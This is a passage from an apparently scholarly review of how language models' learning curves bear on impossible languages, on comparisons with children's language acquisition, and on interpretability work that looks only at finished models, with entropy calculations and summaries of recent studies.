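A simple calculation shows whether a perplexity gap reflects how well the networks have learned or only that one language is less predictable than the other.

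Let *X* be an English sentence and *f* a rule for reordering it. If *f* is reversible, meaning that nobody who knows the rule could mistake which English sentence an altered one came from, then each altered sentence is exactly as probable as its original. The entropy *H*, which is the lowest average surprisal per sentence that any predictor could achieve, is therefore unchanged:

*H*(*f*(*X*)) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *P*(*x*) = *H*(*X*)

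Reordering may shift the surprisal to different words. In a reversed sentence the full stop comes first and is easy to predict, while the word after it is harder to predict than it was in English. But the total surprisal and the number of tokens stay the same, so the best attainable perplexity does too. A lasting gap in perplexity between English and a reversible reordering must therefore come from the learner.

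Random shuffling is not reversible. A sentence of *n* different tokens has *n*! equally likely orders, which add log₂ *n*! bits of uncertainty to the choice of tokens. In English, the order is much easier to guess once the tokens are known. The unavoidable gap per sentence is

log₂ *n*! − *H*(order | tokens)

where the second term is the remaining uncertainty about English word order. For nine tokens, log₂ 9! is 18.5 bits. If English order costs 4 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gap is 14.5 bits, or 1.6 bits per token. That triples the perplexity, and no amount of training can reduce it. The random shuffle had the worst curve in Kallini and colleagues' experiment, but much of its distance from English is no evidence about learnability.

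The shuffles that depend on sentence length are reversible, so they are fairer tests. Their gap could still mean that GPT-2 learns the rule slowly or that it cannot represent it well. A model that processes text from left to right does not have the sentence's length in advance, so it would have to account for the shuffles for every likely length. The models did learn something about these rules, because each predicted its own shuffle better than the others.

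The marker R raises the same issue. Its random position makes the text harder to predict, so Kallini and colleagues also inserted it at the same places in the control, without changing anything else there. If they had left the marker out, the control would have been easier to predict than the reversed text for a reason unrelated to reversal.

An alteration can also make a language more predictable. If it turns two English word orders into one, sentences that differed only in that order become identical, and entropy falls. The altered language can then have lower perplexity even though the network has learned it no better.

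### Twelve languages with parallel text

*Anything Goes?* extends the comparison to 12 languages from four families. The researchers collected translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English, so that differences in content would not affect the results. They trained GPT-2 small three times on each language and on nine reversible alterations of it, and tested the models every 100 steps up to step 1,200.

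The Arabic results show how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. The table lists the training steps at which each altered version's perplexity differed significantly from real Arabic's, after correction for multiple tests.

| Altered version of Arabic | Steps with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Tokens reordered in groups of 2 | 200–500 |
| Tokens reordered in groups of 3 | 200–700 |
| Tokens reordered in groups of 5 | 200–800 |
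| Whole sentence reversed | 100–600 |
| Tokens reordered in groups of 10 | 200–1,200 |
| Even-numbered tokens first | 100–1,200 |
| Three shuffles that depend on sentence length | 200–1,200 (one also at 100) |

From step 200 to step 500, all nine versions differed from real Arabic. From step 900 onward, four of them no longer did. Someone who tested only the final models could have concluded that GPT-2 learns reversed Arabic as easily as real Arabic, although the curves had separated early on and later moved closer together without meeting.

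In Dutch, Russian and Turkish, the differences remained significant throughout. In Chinese, English, German and Romanian, as in Arabic, the local shuffles became harder to tell apart from the original.

The study also found that GPT-2 only partly separates real languages as a group from impossible ones. English with its tokens reordered in groups of three had lower perplexity than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. A simple classifier that used the perplexities to sort the two kinds reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Comparing across languages is a weaker test of learnability than comparing a language with its own reordering, because real languages may differ in predictability even when they express the same content.

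In another experiment, the researchers rearranged only noun phrases, in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. Some orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun are common in the world's languages, while others appear in none. All five fixed orders they tried, including two that no known language uses, gave lower perplexity than the original text, although not every difference was significant. The researchers suspect an entropy effect, in which a fixed order removes the variation found in natural text. English, for example, usually has the order in *the three interesting books* but also allows *a beautiful five days*.

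They added a minimal-pair test to reduce the problem. One model trained on the original language and one trained on an altered order each chose between the two versions of a sentence, and the score was

(share of pairs on which the first prefers the original) − (share on which the second prefers the altered order)

A positive score means the model of the natural language learned its own order more reliably. Scores were positive in all four languages for the two orders that no known language uses, a difference that perplexity had not shown. But the researchers ran this test only on the final checkpoint, so the results can't show which order the models learned first.

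Xu and colleagues also found that perplexity and targeted tests could give conflicting results in their study of implausible versions of English and Japanese. The altered languages break statistical tendencies of human languages but may not be impossible. The researchers acknowledge that altering the text may have introduced errors, which could explain some or all of the differences in learning. Random errors raise the lowest attainable perplexity, as random shuffling does, so the advantage for real English during training may partly reflect cleaner text.

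### Nine languages with no overall preference

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached the opposite conclusion using nine languages and six alterations of each. They trained GPT-2 for 3,000 steps on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and measured perplexity every 100 steps. For each of the 54 pairs of a real language and its altered version, they averaged the difference in perplexity over training. The real language had the lower average perplexity in 28 pairs, close to the 27 expected by chance (*p* = 0.892).

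The results differed widely between alterations. Swapping neighbouring words made the language harder in eight of nine cases, while reversing the whole sentence and switching the first and third words each made it harder in only two. The other three alterations together made it harder in 16 of 27 cases. An eight-to-one split in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is weak evidence after six such comparisons. Still, some alterations may make a language harder for GPT-2 while others don't, and a single count over all six would hide that difference.

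A nonsignificant count is also compatible with a moderate preference. With 28 successes out of 54, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying success rate runs from 39% to 65%. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they are not, because several alterations share one control.

The mean gap has another weakness here. Ziv and colleagues calculated it from raw perplexities, which are far larger at the start of training, so an early gap can outweigh all the later ones. Suppose the real language has a perplexity of 1,000 at step 100 and the altered one 1,050, and that the real language is then 1 point worse at each of the other 29 checkpoints. The average gap is (−50 + 29)/30 = −0.7, which counts as a preference for the real language, although the altered one had the lower perplexity at 29 of the 30 checkpoints. Averaging the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, would largely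 avoid this. The same weakness could equally produce false preferences for impossible languages, so the count is less reliable, but the direction of any error is unknown.

Ziv and colleagues list technical differences that might explain why their results depart from earlier ones:

| | Kallini and colleagues | *Anything Goes?* | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | 12 | 9 |
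| Tokens | word pieces | mostly word pieces | whole words |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 300 steps | 120 steps | none |
| Training steps | 3,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Runs per language version | 5 | 3 | apparently 1 |

The reported computing time of about 81 hours, at about an hour per run, suggests one run for each of the 81 combinations of language and text version. Chance differences between seeds may therefore have determined the outcome of many close comparisons.

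When Kallini and colleagues shuffle tokens that are pieces of words, the parts of *bookshelf* can end up in different places, so the network has to reassemble words as well as sentences. Shuffling whole words avoids this. Some of the difficulty in the earlier experiments may therefore come from broken words and have nothing to do with human grammar.

Warm-up is a less obvious explanation. Kallini and colleagues repeated their training with 1,000 and 4,000 warm-up steps, and the ranking of the languages did not change. But they did not try training without warm-up, which could disturb the early period when the curves are furthest apart.

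Ziv and colleagues argue that results of this kind should not depend on the tokenizer or training procedure if they are to explain why some languages exist and others do not. This is a reasonable demand on a theory of human language, but both sets of curves could still be right, since changing the tokenizer or training procedure makes a different learner.

### Larger models

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gaps shrink in larger models by training models of up to 14 billion parameters on altered versions of a 10-million-word BabyLM text. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered version than on its control.

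| Altered version | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Shuffle by sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Reversal after a marker | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

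In the largest model, the gaps were below 3% for partial reversal and the late verb marker, but still 10% or more for the shuffles. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammatical structure, so they can master a language whose meaning remains recoverable.

The results for the random shuffle match the entropy calculation. A better model predicts English word order better but cannot predict a random order any better, so the gap for the random shuffle should grow. Within the Qwen family it rose from 33.6% to 39.3%, while the gaps for the reversible alterations fell.

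These models differ in prior training as well as size. Llama and Qwen had already trained on 9 and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered languages. Most of the fall in the gap for the verb marker, from 32.9% to 2.2%, came between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen. Making Qwen 28 times larger reduced the gap by only one more percentage point. The three-billion-parameter Llama had a gap six times that of a Qwen one-sixth its size. So prior training and other differences between model families probably matter as much as scale.

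A model pretrained on English can learn a reversible alteration as a code for English, which is a different task from learning the altered language from scratch. The results show that large pretrained models adapt well to some impossible languages. To find out whether size itself removes the difference in learnability between possible and impossible languages, researchers would have to train models of several sizes from random weights and compare their checkpoints.

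A small average gap may also hide a larger one on the tokens that matter. In the largest Qwen, the late marker raised perplexity from 2.47 to 2.50, an increase of 0.017 bits per token. If markers make up 2% of the tokens and account for the whole increase, the gap at each marker averages about 0.9 bits. Measuring surprisal at the markers would test this.

Architecture may explain part of the conflict between the earliest studies. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 and LSTMs on English, on fully reversed English, and on a version that places negation according to whether a sentence has an odd or even number of words. GPT-2 learned English best and reversed English worst, while the LSTMs learned all three about equally well. That would fit both Mitchell and Bowers's result and Kallini and colleagues', but Wang and Ma trained only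 one model per condition and caution against drawing statistical conclusions.

### Disagreements about the curves

Part of the dispute is factual, and further training runs could settle it. *Anything Goes?* found a fairly consistent advantage for real languages over their own reorderings, while Ziv and colleagues found no overall preference. Researchers could train models on the same languages and alterations with word pieces and with whole words, each with and without warm-up, using several seeds for every combination. The likely cause is broken words if the advantage appears only with word pieces, or the training schedule if the advantage disappears only without warm-up.

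Researchers also disagree about the size of the gaps. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of the researchers behind the GPT-2 experiment, wrote an article arguing that language models can inform linguistics. In an invited commentary on it for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Bowers and Mitchell write that Kallini and colleagues found two impossible languages harder than English and several others almost as easy. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that every impossible version was harder.

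These descriptions largely fit the same curves. The controls had the lowest perplexities, but the margins were small for the reverse and hop languages. Neither side has stated a standard for calling a language "almost as easy" to learn. Steps to criterion would provide one by distinguishing an impossible language that takes 5% longer to reach a given loss from one that takes twice as long. For the hop languages, the criterion should apply to surprisal at the markers.

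### Disagreements about what the curves imply

For Bowers and Mitchell, a clear advantage for English would not answer Chomsky. They point out that the hardest languages are random or combine many arbitrary rules. A shuffle that depends on sentence length, for example, uses a separate word order for each length, and any learner should find many orders harder than one. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They argue that a model will therefore inevitably struggle with some impossible languages, but that learning even one shows that the model lacks human restrictions.

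The entropy calculation shows that the point about randomness is correct. The point about complexity is also strong, because a reversible rule can leave the best attainable loss unchanged and still take much longer to learn. A general preference for simple rules could explain the slower learning without any bias specific to language. The theorems are a weaker objection, because they imply that every learner has weaknesses but not which ones, and a model whose weaknesses matched those of humans would still be informative.

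The most useful comparisons are therefore between rules of similar simplicity. The hop languages come closest to this, but the linguist Tim Hunter argued in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not compared impossible languages with constituency-based ones. Constituents are groups of words, such as *his very messy bookshelf*, that act as a unit, and linguists generally hold that grammatical rules refer to them. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) accept that constituents matter here and welcome the new pairs of languages that Hunter proposes.

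In the hop control, the marker comes directly after the verb, a position that a model could learn by counting zero words. Comparing it with a marker four words later changes the distance but does not test a rule about constituents against a rule about counting. A better control might put the marker after the verb's object, however long that is, and use sentences in which the marker falls four words after the verb on average. If models still learned the control faster, a preference for short distances could not easily explain the difference.

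Futrell and Mahowald reject the standard that Bowers and Mitchell apply. They argue that a model can share some human biases but not all, and that it can be informative without failing on every impossible language. They add that humans may not meet the standard either. In the study by Musso and colleagues, participants learned the impossible rules of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real ones.

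Mitchell and Bowers had cited the same study for their own side, because participants responded faster to the natural rules and showed different brain activity. Both readings are accurate but rely on different measurements. The participants were adults who already spoke German, so their success does not show that a child could acquire such a language as a mother tongue.

The two sides also draw different conclusions about innate knowledge. Ziv and colleagues argue that if models without built-in linguistic biases preferred possible languages, this would be evidence against the theory that humans need such biases. They found no preference, so they see no such evidence. Futrell and Mahowald think a preference shows that the biases needed for language may be softer than a universal grammar and useful for other tasks too, as a bias toward nearby words would be. They don't regard it as evidence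 against innate biases.

Kallini and Potts propose changing the models rather than judging the current ones. Researchers would train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and then alter the architecture to separate the pairs more sharply. For example, GPT-2 has nearly perfect memory for the text in its context, so a version with weaker memory might have a stronger bias toward local rules. Even if a model separated the pairs perfectly, the result would bear on humans only under a linking hypothesis, in this case that the model's limited memory corresponds to human memory. Kallini and Potts also suspect that human learning is a matter of degree, in which case the relevant human evidence would be differences in how easily people learn languages, rather than a sharp line between learnable and unlearnable ones.

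## Comparing a model's learning with human learning

Researchers need a linking hypothesis whenever they use a network's learning curve to explain how people learn, whether or not the language is an impossible one. The network's final score contributes little to such an explanation. Adults master nearly all of the grammar in these tests, but a network that does the same may have learned it in a completely different way. The mistakes a network makes during training can help show whether it learns as people do, and psychologists have records of children's mistakes for comparison.

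### The past-tense debate

English-speaking children often say *went* at first, then sometimes *goed*, and finally *went* again. Psychologists call this U-shaped learning, because accuracy falls and then recovers. In the usual explanation, which Bunzeck and Zarrieß summarise, children start by memorising common past-tense forms one at a time. Later they work out the *-ed* pattern and apply it to irregular verbs too, a mistake they gradually stop making.

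Errors such as *I eated* are evidence that children have learned a pattern. A child may have memorised *walked*, but probably did not copy *eated* from an adult. Such errors can occur only where a pattern has exceptions, as Alhama and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner noun combinations*.

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to produce the past tense of English verbs. Its accuracy on irregular verbs dipped and recovered, much as children's does. The network contained no explicit rules, so they argued that children might not need any either. The dip was central to this argument, because a program with an explicit *-ed* rule and a list of exceptions could have matched the network's final score.

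Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the dip in the network's accuracy on irregular verbs came mainly from the order in which it received the verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had trained it first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. Accuracy on the irregular verbs fell when they added 410 more verbs, about four-fifths of them regular. Pinker and Prince found no comparable jump in the share of regular verbs in children's speech. The network's learning curve had a similar shape to the children's, but children had not experienced the sudden increase in regular verbs that caused the network's dip.

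The dip in children's accuracy is also smaller than the term "U-shaped" suggests. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, found that children typically added *-ed* to only about 2.5% of their irregular past-tense forms. A network whose accuracy fell to 50% would show a U-shaped curve, but the dip would be far too large. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained an LSTM on the past tense, and its accuracy rose and fell repeatedly instead of dipping once.

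### From a network's curve to human learning

An argument from a network's learning curve to human learning has three premises:

1. The network learned pattern A before pattern B, or learned at a particular rate.
2. Points in the network's training correspond to points in a person's experience.
3. A linking hypothesis holds, so that the score on the network's test corresponds to something researchers can observe in people.

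Together these support a prediction, for example that people also learn A before B. Explaining why people learn in that order requires the further assumption that the order has the same cause in people as in the model. This assumption was the weakest part of Rumelhart and McClelland's argument, and a closer match between the learning curves would not have strengthened it.

### Measuring the order of learning

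Learning curves for grammar are less regular than their averages. Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested ten models on all 67 sets of BLiMP. Four were small Llama models that they trained on BabyLM text, and six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used 19 checkpoints per model, ten of them in the first tenth of training, and sorted the 670 curves by eye with the help of fitted polynomials.

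| Shape of curve | Llama models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast rise, then flat | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Slow start, fast rise, then flat | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Dip, then recovery (U-shaped) | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Flat throughout | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Decline or lasting fluctuation | 27.2% | 22.4% |

When Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged the curves within each area of grammar, the averages for the largest Pythia model mostly rose fast and then levelled off. So even if the averages show a network learning one area of grammar before another, many patterns within those areas may not follow that order.

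Even a network's U-shaped curve may have little in common with a child's. A child's curve starts high because the child has memorised correct forms, whereas a network's may start near 50%, which is chance level. It may then fall as the network picks up a misleading preference, and rise as it learns the pattern.

Some networks keep making the mistakes they made early in training. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words of BabyLM text for 30,800 steps. For each BLiMP set, they compared the model's average perplexity on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, first over the first 30% of checkpoints and then over the last 30%. The grammatical sentences had lower perplexity in both periods on 34 sets, and only in the later period on nine. On the remaining 24, the ungrammatical sentences had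 lower perplexity in both periods, although the model had corrected one of these sets by the last five checkpoints. Testing only the finished model would have revealed the failures but not that they began early in training.

Manna and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck because it first learns which words tend to follow each other. One set contrasts *Patrick is irritating to talk to* with the ungrammatical *Patrick is about to talk to*. In a large corpus of American English, *about* follows *is* 649 times as often as *irritating* does, so a model that relies on pairs of neighbouring words will favour the wrong sentence. Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models did go through a stage when their predictions resembled word-pair statistics.

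The evidence for this explanation is still limited. Manna and colleagues first sorted the sets by outcome and then judged by inspection whether word pairs would favour the grammatical sentences. They excluded sets with badly matched sentences or hardly any difference in perplexity. The explanation fitted 12 of the 14 remaining sets that the model got wrong and all 30 of those it got right early. They had not yet built a word-pair model to check these judgements.

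If the explanation is right, the model makes these errors by following the frequency of two neighbouring words, whereas a child who says *goed* has extended a real pattern too far. Larger models may also avoid these errors, since Bunzeck and Zarrieß found scores well below 50% only sporadically in theirs.

The tests can also make a model appear to learn one thing before another. Scivetti and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia at 19 checkpoints on the form and meaning of *let alone*, *much less*, *not to mention* and *never mind*. One test of form used the ungrammatical sentence *A tiny rock, let alone a huge one, I couldn't lift*, which they treat as acceptable when *and* replaces *let alone*.

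The test of meaning compared two continuations of *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one*, one in which lifting the tiny rock is easier and one in which it is harder. General knowledge already favours "easier", so an item counted as correct only if the model's preference for "easier" was stronger with *let alone* in the sentence than when *or* replaced it.

Accuracy on form peaked much earlier in training than accuracy on meaning. From one checkpoint to the next, gains in form were almost unrelated to gains in meaning, whereas gains in meaning were moderately correlated (0.48) with gains on a test of physical relations between objects. Construction Grammar is a family of linguistic theories in which speakers store form and meaning together as one unit. A network that learns the form long before the meaning therefore looks like a poor model of such a speaker.

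However, the meaning test also requires knowledge of rocks and lifting, and Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of test are inherently different. The model might therefore have connected *let alone* with a scale earlier without showing it on these items. The study includes no human learners, so it can't show whether children also learn the form first.

### Matching training to experience

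A child hears roughly 100,000 to 1 million words a month, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). This tenfold range makes it hard to convert training steps into months of childhood.

*Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* shows how much the conversion can matter. Its models trained on German, Swedish, Persian or Basque for 10,000 steps, then on a mixture of that language and English for 20,000 more. Each language had 10 million words, transcribed as speech sounds. The models that began with German or Persian led briefly on a test that pairs real English words with plausible invented ones. After 1,000 steps with English, all of the models scored near 88%.

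At the end of training, the averages for the four starting languages ranged from 86.8% to 87.3%. German, one of the two languages with an early lead, had the lowest average. The final averages were therefore no evidence that the starting language had ever helped with English words.

On a test of six simple grammatical patterns in English, by contrast, the finished models scored 76.1% after German, 74.9% after Swedish, 70.7% after Basque and 69.5% after Persian. German and Swedish are closer to English in syntax, but they are also related to it and share vocabulary with it, so syntax alone may not explain the gap.

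The brief lead on words resembles an effect reported in bilingual children, in which knowing one language can speed up learning another. But nobody can say how long a similar lead should last in a child. Each training step covered 32 sequences of up to 512 symbols, so 1,000 steps covered up to 16.4 million symbols. If a word averages five symbols, including its boundary marker, that is up to about 3.3 million words across the two languages. At Frank's rates, a child would take between three months and nearly three years to hear that many.

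An exact word count would not solve the problem either, because repetition may affect children and networks differently. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, based a task for networks on earlier experiments with infants. Each sentence consisted of three invented words followed by the same three with the first two swapped (ABC–BAC). In the earlier experiments, 14-month-olds extended word-order rules to new sentences after hearing as few as eight examples four times each.

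Friedman and colleagues used BabyBERTa, a small model designed to learn from roughly the amount of language a child hears. With ten passes through the data, it learned nothing from 1,000 sentences but began to learn the rule from 2,000. That is 250 times as many distinct sentences as the infants needed, and 625 times as many total exposures (20,000 against 32). The model learned nothing from four passes through 4,000 sentences, or 16,000 exposures.

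More repetition therefore helped the networks learn from fewer sentences. In one of the infant experiments, by contrast, success depended on how many different sentences followed the rule, not on how often each occurred.

Infants and BabyBERTa also reacted differently to exceptions. Infants given 16 training sentences learned the rule when five broke it but not when six did. This fits the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, under which a learner can tolerate at most *N*/ln *N* exceptions among *N* items, or 5.77 among 16. BabyBERTa's accuracy showed no significant drop at the predicted limit in any of six tests, and matching training steps to months of age differently would not remove this difference from infants.

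The comparison puts BabyBERTa at a disadvantage, though, because the infants had been hearing language for 14 months, while each network started from random weights. Friedman and colleagues also tested the networks only after training, so their results don't show when during training the rule appeared.

### Word learning that speeds up

Frank's own study deals with the mapping problem more directly. It uses a model of vocabulary growth in which a child's chance *p* of saying a word depends on age *t* in months:

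ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *c* + κ·ln(*t*/18) − δ

Here *c* is the child's level at 18 months, δ is the difficulty of the word, and κ (kappa) sets how fast the odds grow with age. If κ is 1, the odds are proportional to age. They are then also proportional to the total number of words heard, provided the child hears words at a steady rate. If κ is above 1, later input counts for more than earlier input. The table shows this for a word that a child has a 50% chance of saying at 18 months.

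| Age | κ = 1 | κ = 10.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40% | 1.3% |
| 18 months | 50% | 50% |
| 24 months | 57% | 95% |

Frank fitted the model to parents' reports of which words their children said. The reports covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, with at least three reports per child. Average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five datasets, and κ was above 1 for 99.5% of children in the fitted distribution.

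For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of conversation between children and adults, about as much language as a three-year-old has heard. Frank measured learning by the surprisal of words from the parents' checklists. The slope of a word's S-shaped learning curve, plotted against the logarithm of the amount of training data, gives a value comparable to κ. These values clustered around 1 across checkpoints.

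Those checkpoints came from runs of 20 passes through the same text. After the first pass, a checkpoint has already been trained on everything a three-year-old has heard, so it is a poor stand-in for a two-year-old. Frank therefore also trained 180 separate models, ten on each of 18 amounts of text, from 0.5 million to 24 million words. Each model finished its own training schedule, which also avoided the disadvantage of checkpoints taken partway through a schedule. These models showed no acceleration either.

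A second comparison used the share of the remaining avoidable loss that a learner removes each time its data grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). For GPT-2 the share was about 0.32 at every amount of data, while for children it rose with age. The rise alone does not prove acceleration, because the share would also rise for a learner with κ = 1 as it approached the checklist's ceiling. But that learner's share could never exceed 1, and the children's did.

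The comparison still needs a linking hypothesis, because the children's κ comes from words that parents hear them say, while the models' κ comes from how well they predict words in context. A child may understand a word for months before saying it. Better control of speech would also add many words to a parent's report at once, raising κ even if the child had learned no new meanings. Frank acknowledges that the reports reflect general speaking ability as well as vocabulary. Comprehension would be closer to prediction, but parents report it less reliably.

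If the acceleration is real, it could come from the brain maturing, from faster recognition of words, or from children using the language they know to work out new words. Frank considers simple changes in the input an unlikely cause, partly because parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level. The study measured how well the models fit existing records and did not manipulate any of these causes. A final vocabulary count could have shown that children need far less data than language models, but not that they learn more from each word they hear as they grow older.

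### Reading times

The last checkpoint can be the wrong one to use even when researchers want to model adults. People spend longer on less predictable words, so psycholinguists often test language models by how well their surprisal predicts reading times. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best...*, Oh and Schuler (2023) compared Pythia checkpoints this way. The fit improved until about two billion training tokens and then got worse, although the models kept getting better at predicting text.

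Two billion tokens is about 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, or 0.7%. A study that used only finished models would have found a weaker link between surprisal and reading times than the same models show around step 1,000. In a 2024 follow-up, Oh, Yue and Schuler traced the decline mainly to rare words. Late in training, large models predict rare words so accurately that surprisal no longer reflects the difficulty people have reading them.

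The result supports a narrow linking hypothesis, between a word's surprisal at the best-fitting checkpoint and the time people spend reading it. That checkpoint does not correspond to a reader's lifetime of experience, because even at a million words a month, a person would need more than a century to hear the two billion words the model had seen. It is also not necessarily the best model of what readers know. At about this point in training, the Pythia model that Yao and colleagues tested was still learning subject-verb agreement, which adult readers mastered long ago.

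### Learners unlike children

Some researchers think that models learn too differently from children for the models' learning curves to be informative. Howitt and Lidz, and McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, argued this in commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article about language models and linguistics. Howitt and Lidz's example is islands, which are phrases that a speaker cannot move a word out of to form a question. The same restrictions apply to several other constructions, and linguists explain this by a representation that all the constructions share. Howitt and Lidz argue that language models instead treat evidence for the restrictions in one construction as evidence against them in another.

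*A promise of LLMs*, another commentary on the article, notes that children who hear inconsistent language add regularities that it lacked, whereas most studies of models test only for patterns present in the input. A model that reproduced inconsistent input perfectly would score high on such a test, but would be less like a child because it added no regularities.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that a learner that differs from a child can still show how language learning is possible. If a network without built-in grammatical rules learns a pattern from text, then the text contains enough information for at least one such learner. The network doesn't have to learn in the same order as a child or at the same pace for this argument to hold, so there is no need to convert training steps into months of a child's life. It is enough to know how much data the network used.

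That count often limits what we can conclude. *Let alone* occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, so a full run contains roughly 860,000 examples. At the same rate, 100 million tokens would contain about 290. Scivetti and colleagues found that the models trained on human-sized amounts of text all failed the meaning tests. Pythia's success shows that a network can learn the meaning from a very large amount of text, but it does not show whether a child could learn it from text or speech alone. The failure of the models trained on less text does not settle that question either, since a different network might succeed with the same data.

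Checkpoints can show how little data is enough to learn a pattern. If a network masters the pattern on its first pass through the text, the number of tokens it has processed by then is an upper limit on how many that kind of learner needs. Success after ten passes is weaker evidence that so little data is enough, because the repetition may have been necessary.

Futrell and Mahowald add that a lasting mismatch between models and children would itself be informative. Frank's result suggests a way to use such a mismatch. Researchers could build a network that uses previously learned words to learn new ones, train it on the same 24 million words, and measure κ again. If κ rose well above 1, that would show that this ability can produce acceleration, and they could then test whether it does so in children.

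## What interpretability misses in a finished model

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network works by examining its weights and activations. Most studies examine just the finished model. Its response to any input depends only on its final weights, so checkpoints may seem less necessary than in research on human learning. Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks change during training, criticised this focus on finished models in her 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*.

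### Saphra's argument

Saphra compares the practice to explaining an animal's behaviour without considering evolution. Europeans once believed that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was honoured to have a guest, which is hard to believe after asking how the behaviour evolved. The argument about networks has four premises:

1. When researchers find a readable pattern inside a finished network, they tend to assume that it is there because the network needs it.
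2. Training can produce such patterns in other ways. A pattern may have been useful early on and then lost its function, or it may be a side effect of something else the network learned.
3. Tests on the finished network often cannot tell a useful pattern from a leftover one, even if researchers intervene on its activations.
4. Useful and leftover patterns have different histories, which checkpoints can reveal.

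Saphra concludes that researchers should repeat any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints.

Image classifiers provide the best evidence that a prominent pattern can be unnecessary. They often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one kind of image, such as cats. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra points out that networks performed better when researchers stopped these neurons from developing during training. This shows that the networks did not need the neurons, but it does not show that the neurons were left over from an earlier stage.

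In Saphra's own research, text classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. The final models alone could not show whether one cluster contained slower models that would later have joined the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of each cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some models did move to the better cluster.

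A finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property or that some information is still accessible, and Saphra does not claim that every question needs checkpoints. Researchers need an experiment to establish a cause, even if they have observed training.

### What an intervention can establish

The claim about interventions is the most disputable part of the argument. If a researcher changes one activation and the output changes as predicted, that activation contributes to the output. Two networks with identical weights would give the same result, however they were trained. Kallini and colleagues used interventions of this kind, called interchange interventions, to show where GPT-2 represents a subject's number. Their result for the finished models would stand even if nobody had saved an earlier checkpoint.

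Saphra replies that interventions can put a network into states it never reaches in normal use. Switching off a neuron might ruin a model's French because the neuron interacts with many other parts of the network, even if it has no special role in French. More specifically, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) suggests that later parts of a network may learn to cancel the effect of a leftover pattern. Removing the pattern then disrupts the output because the cancelling signal remains, even though the pattern was doing nothing useful.

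Interventions can also miss a real contribution. Removing information from one part of a network may leave behaviour unchanged because another part carries it too, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their interpretability survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Some methods can create the effect they are meant to detect. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared ways of finding a direction in a network's activations that controls a grammatical choice, such as *is* or *are*. The most effective method, distributed alignment search, searches for the direction that changes the output most when its value is swapped between two sentences. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, its average effect was 10.74 on a log-odds scale, compared with 3.66 for the direction found by a linear probe.

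Arora and colleagues then replaced the answers with arbitrary words, such as *dog* and *give*, for which the model should have no mechanism. After they subtracted the effect on these words, distributed alignment search fell behind the linear probe. The search also found effects in a Pythia model that had not yet been trained.

These are good reasons to use gentler interventions and better controls, but researchers can apply both to a finished model. They don't show that researchers need to know a mechanism's history to establish what it does now. In the cancelling example, the intervention correctly shows that the output depends on the leftover pattern, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network needed the pattern to perform the task.

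Interventions on finished weights cannot show what a network needed in order to learn. For example, induction heads help a language model continue a repeated sequence. After *A B C A B*, they make *C* more probable because it followed the first *A B*. Removing these heads from a finished model shows only that the model relies on them now.

Barez and colleagues describe how Catherine Olsson and colleagues tested whether forming induction heads helps models learn to use earlier text. They changed the architecture so that an induction mechanism could form in one layer instead of two. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. The result for one-layer models would be visible at the end of training, but the researchers needed checkpoints to see the earlier timing in deeper models.

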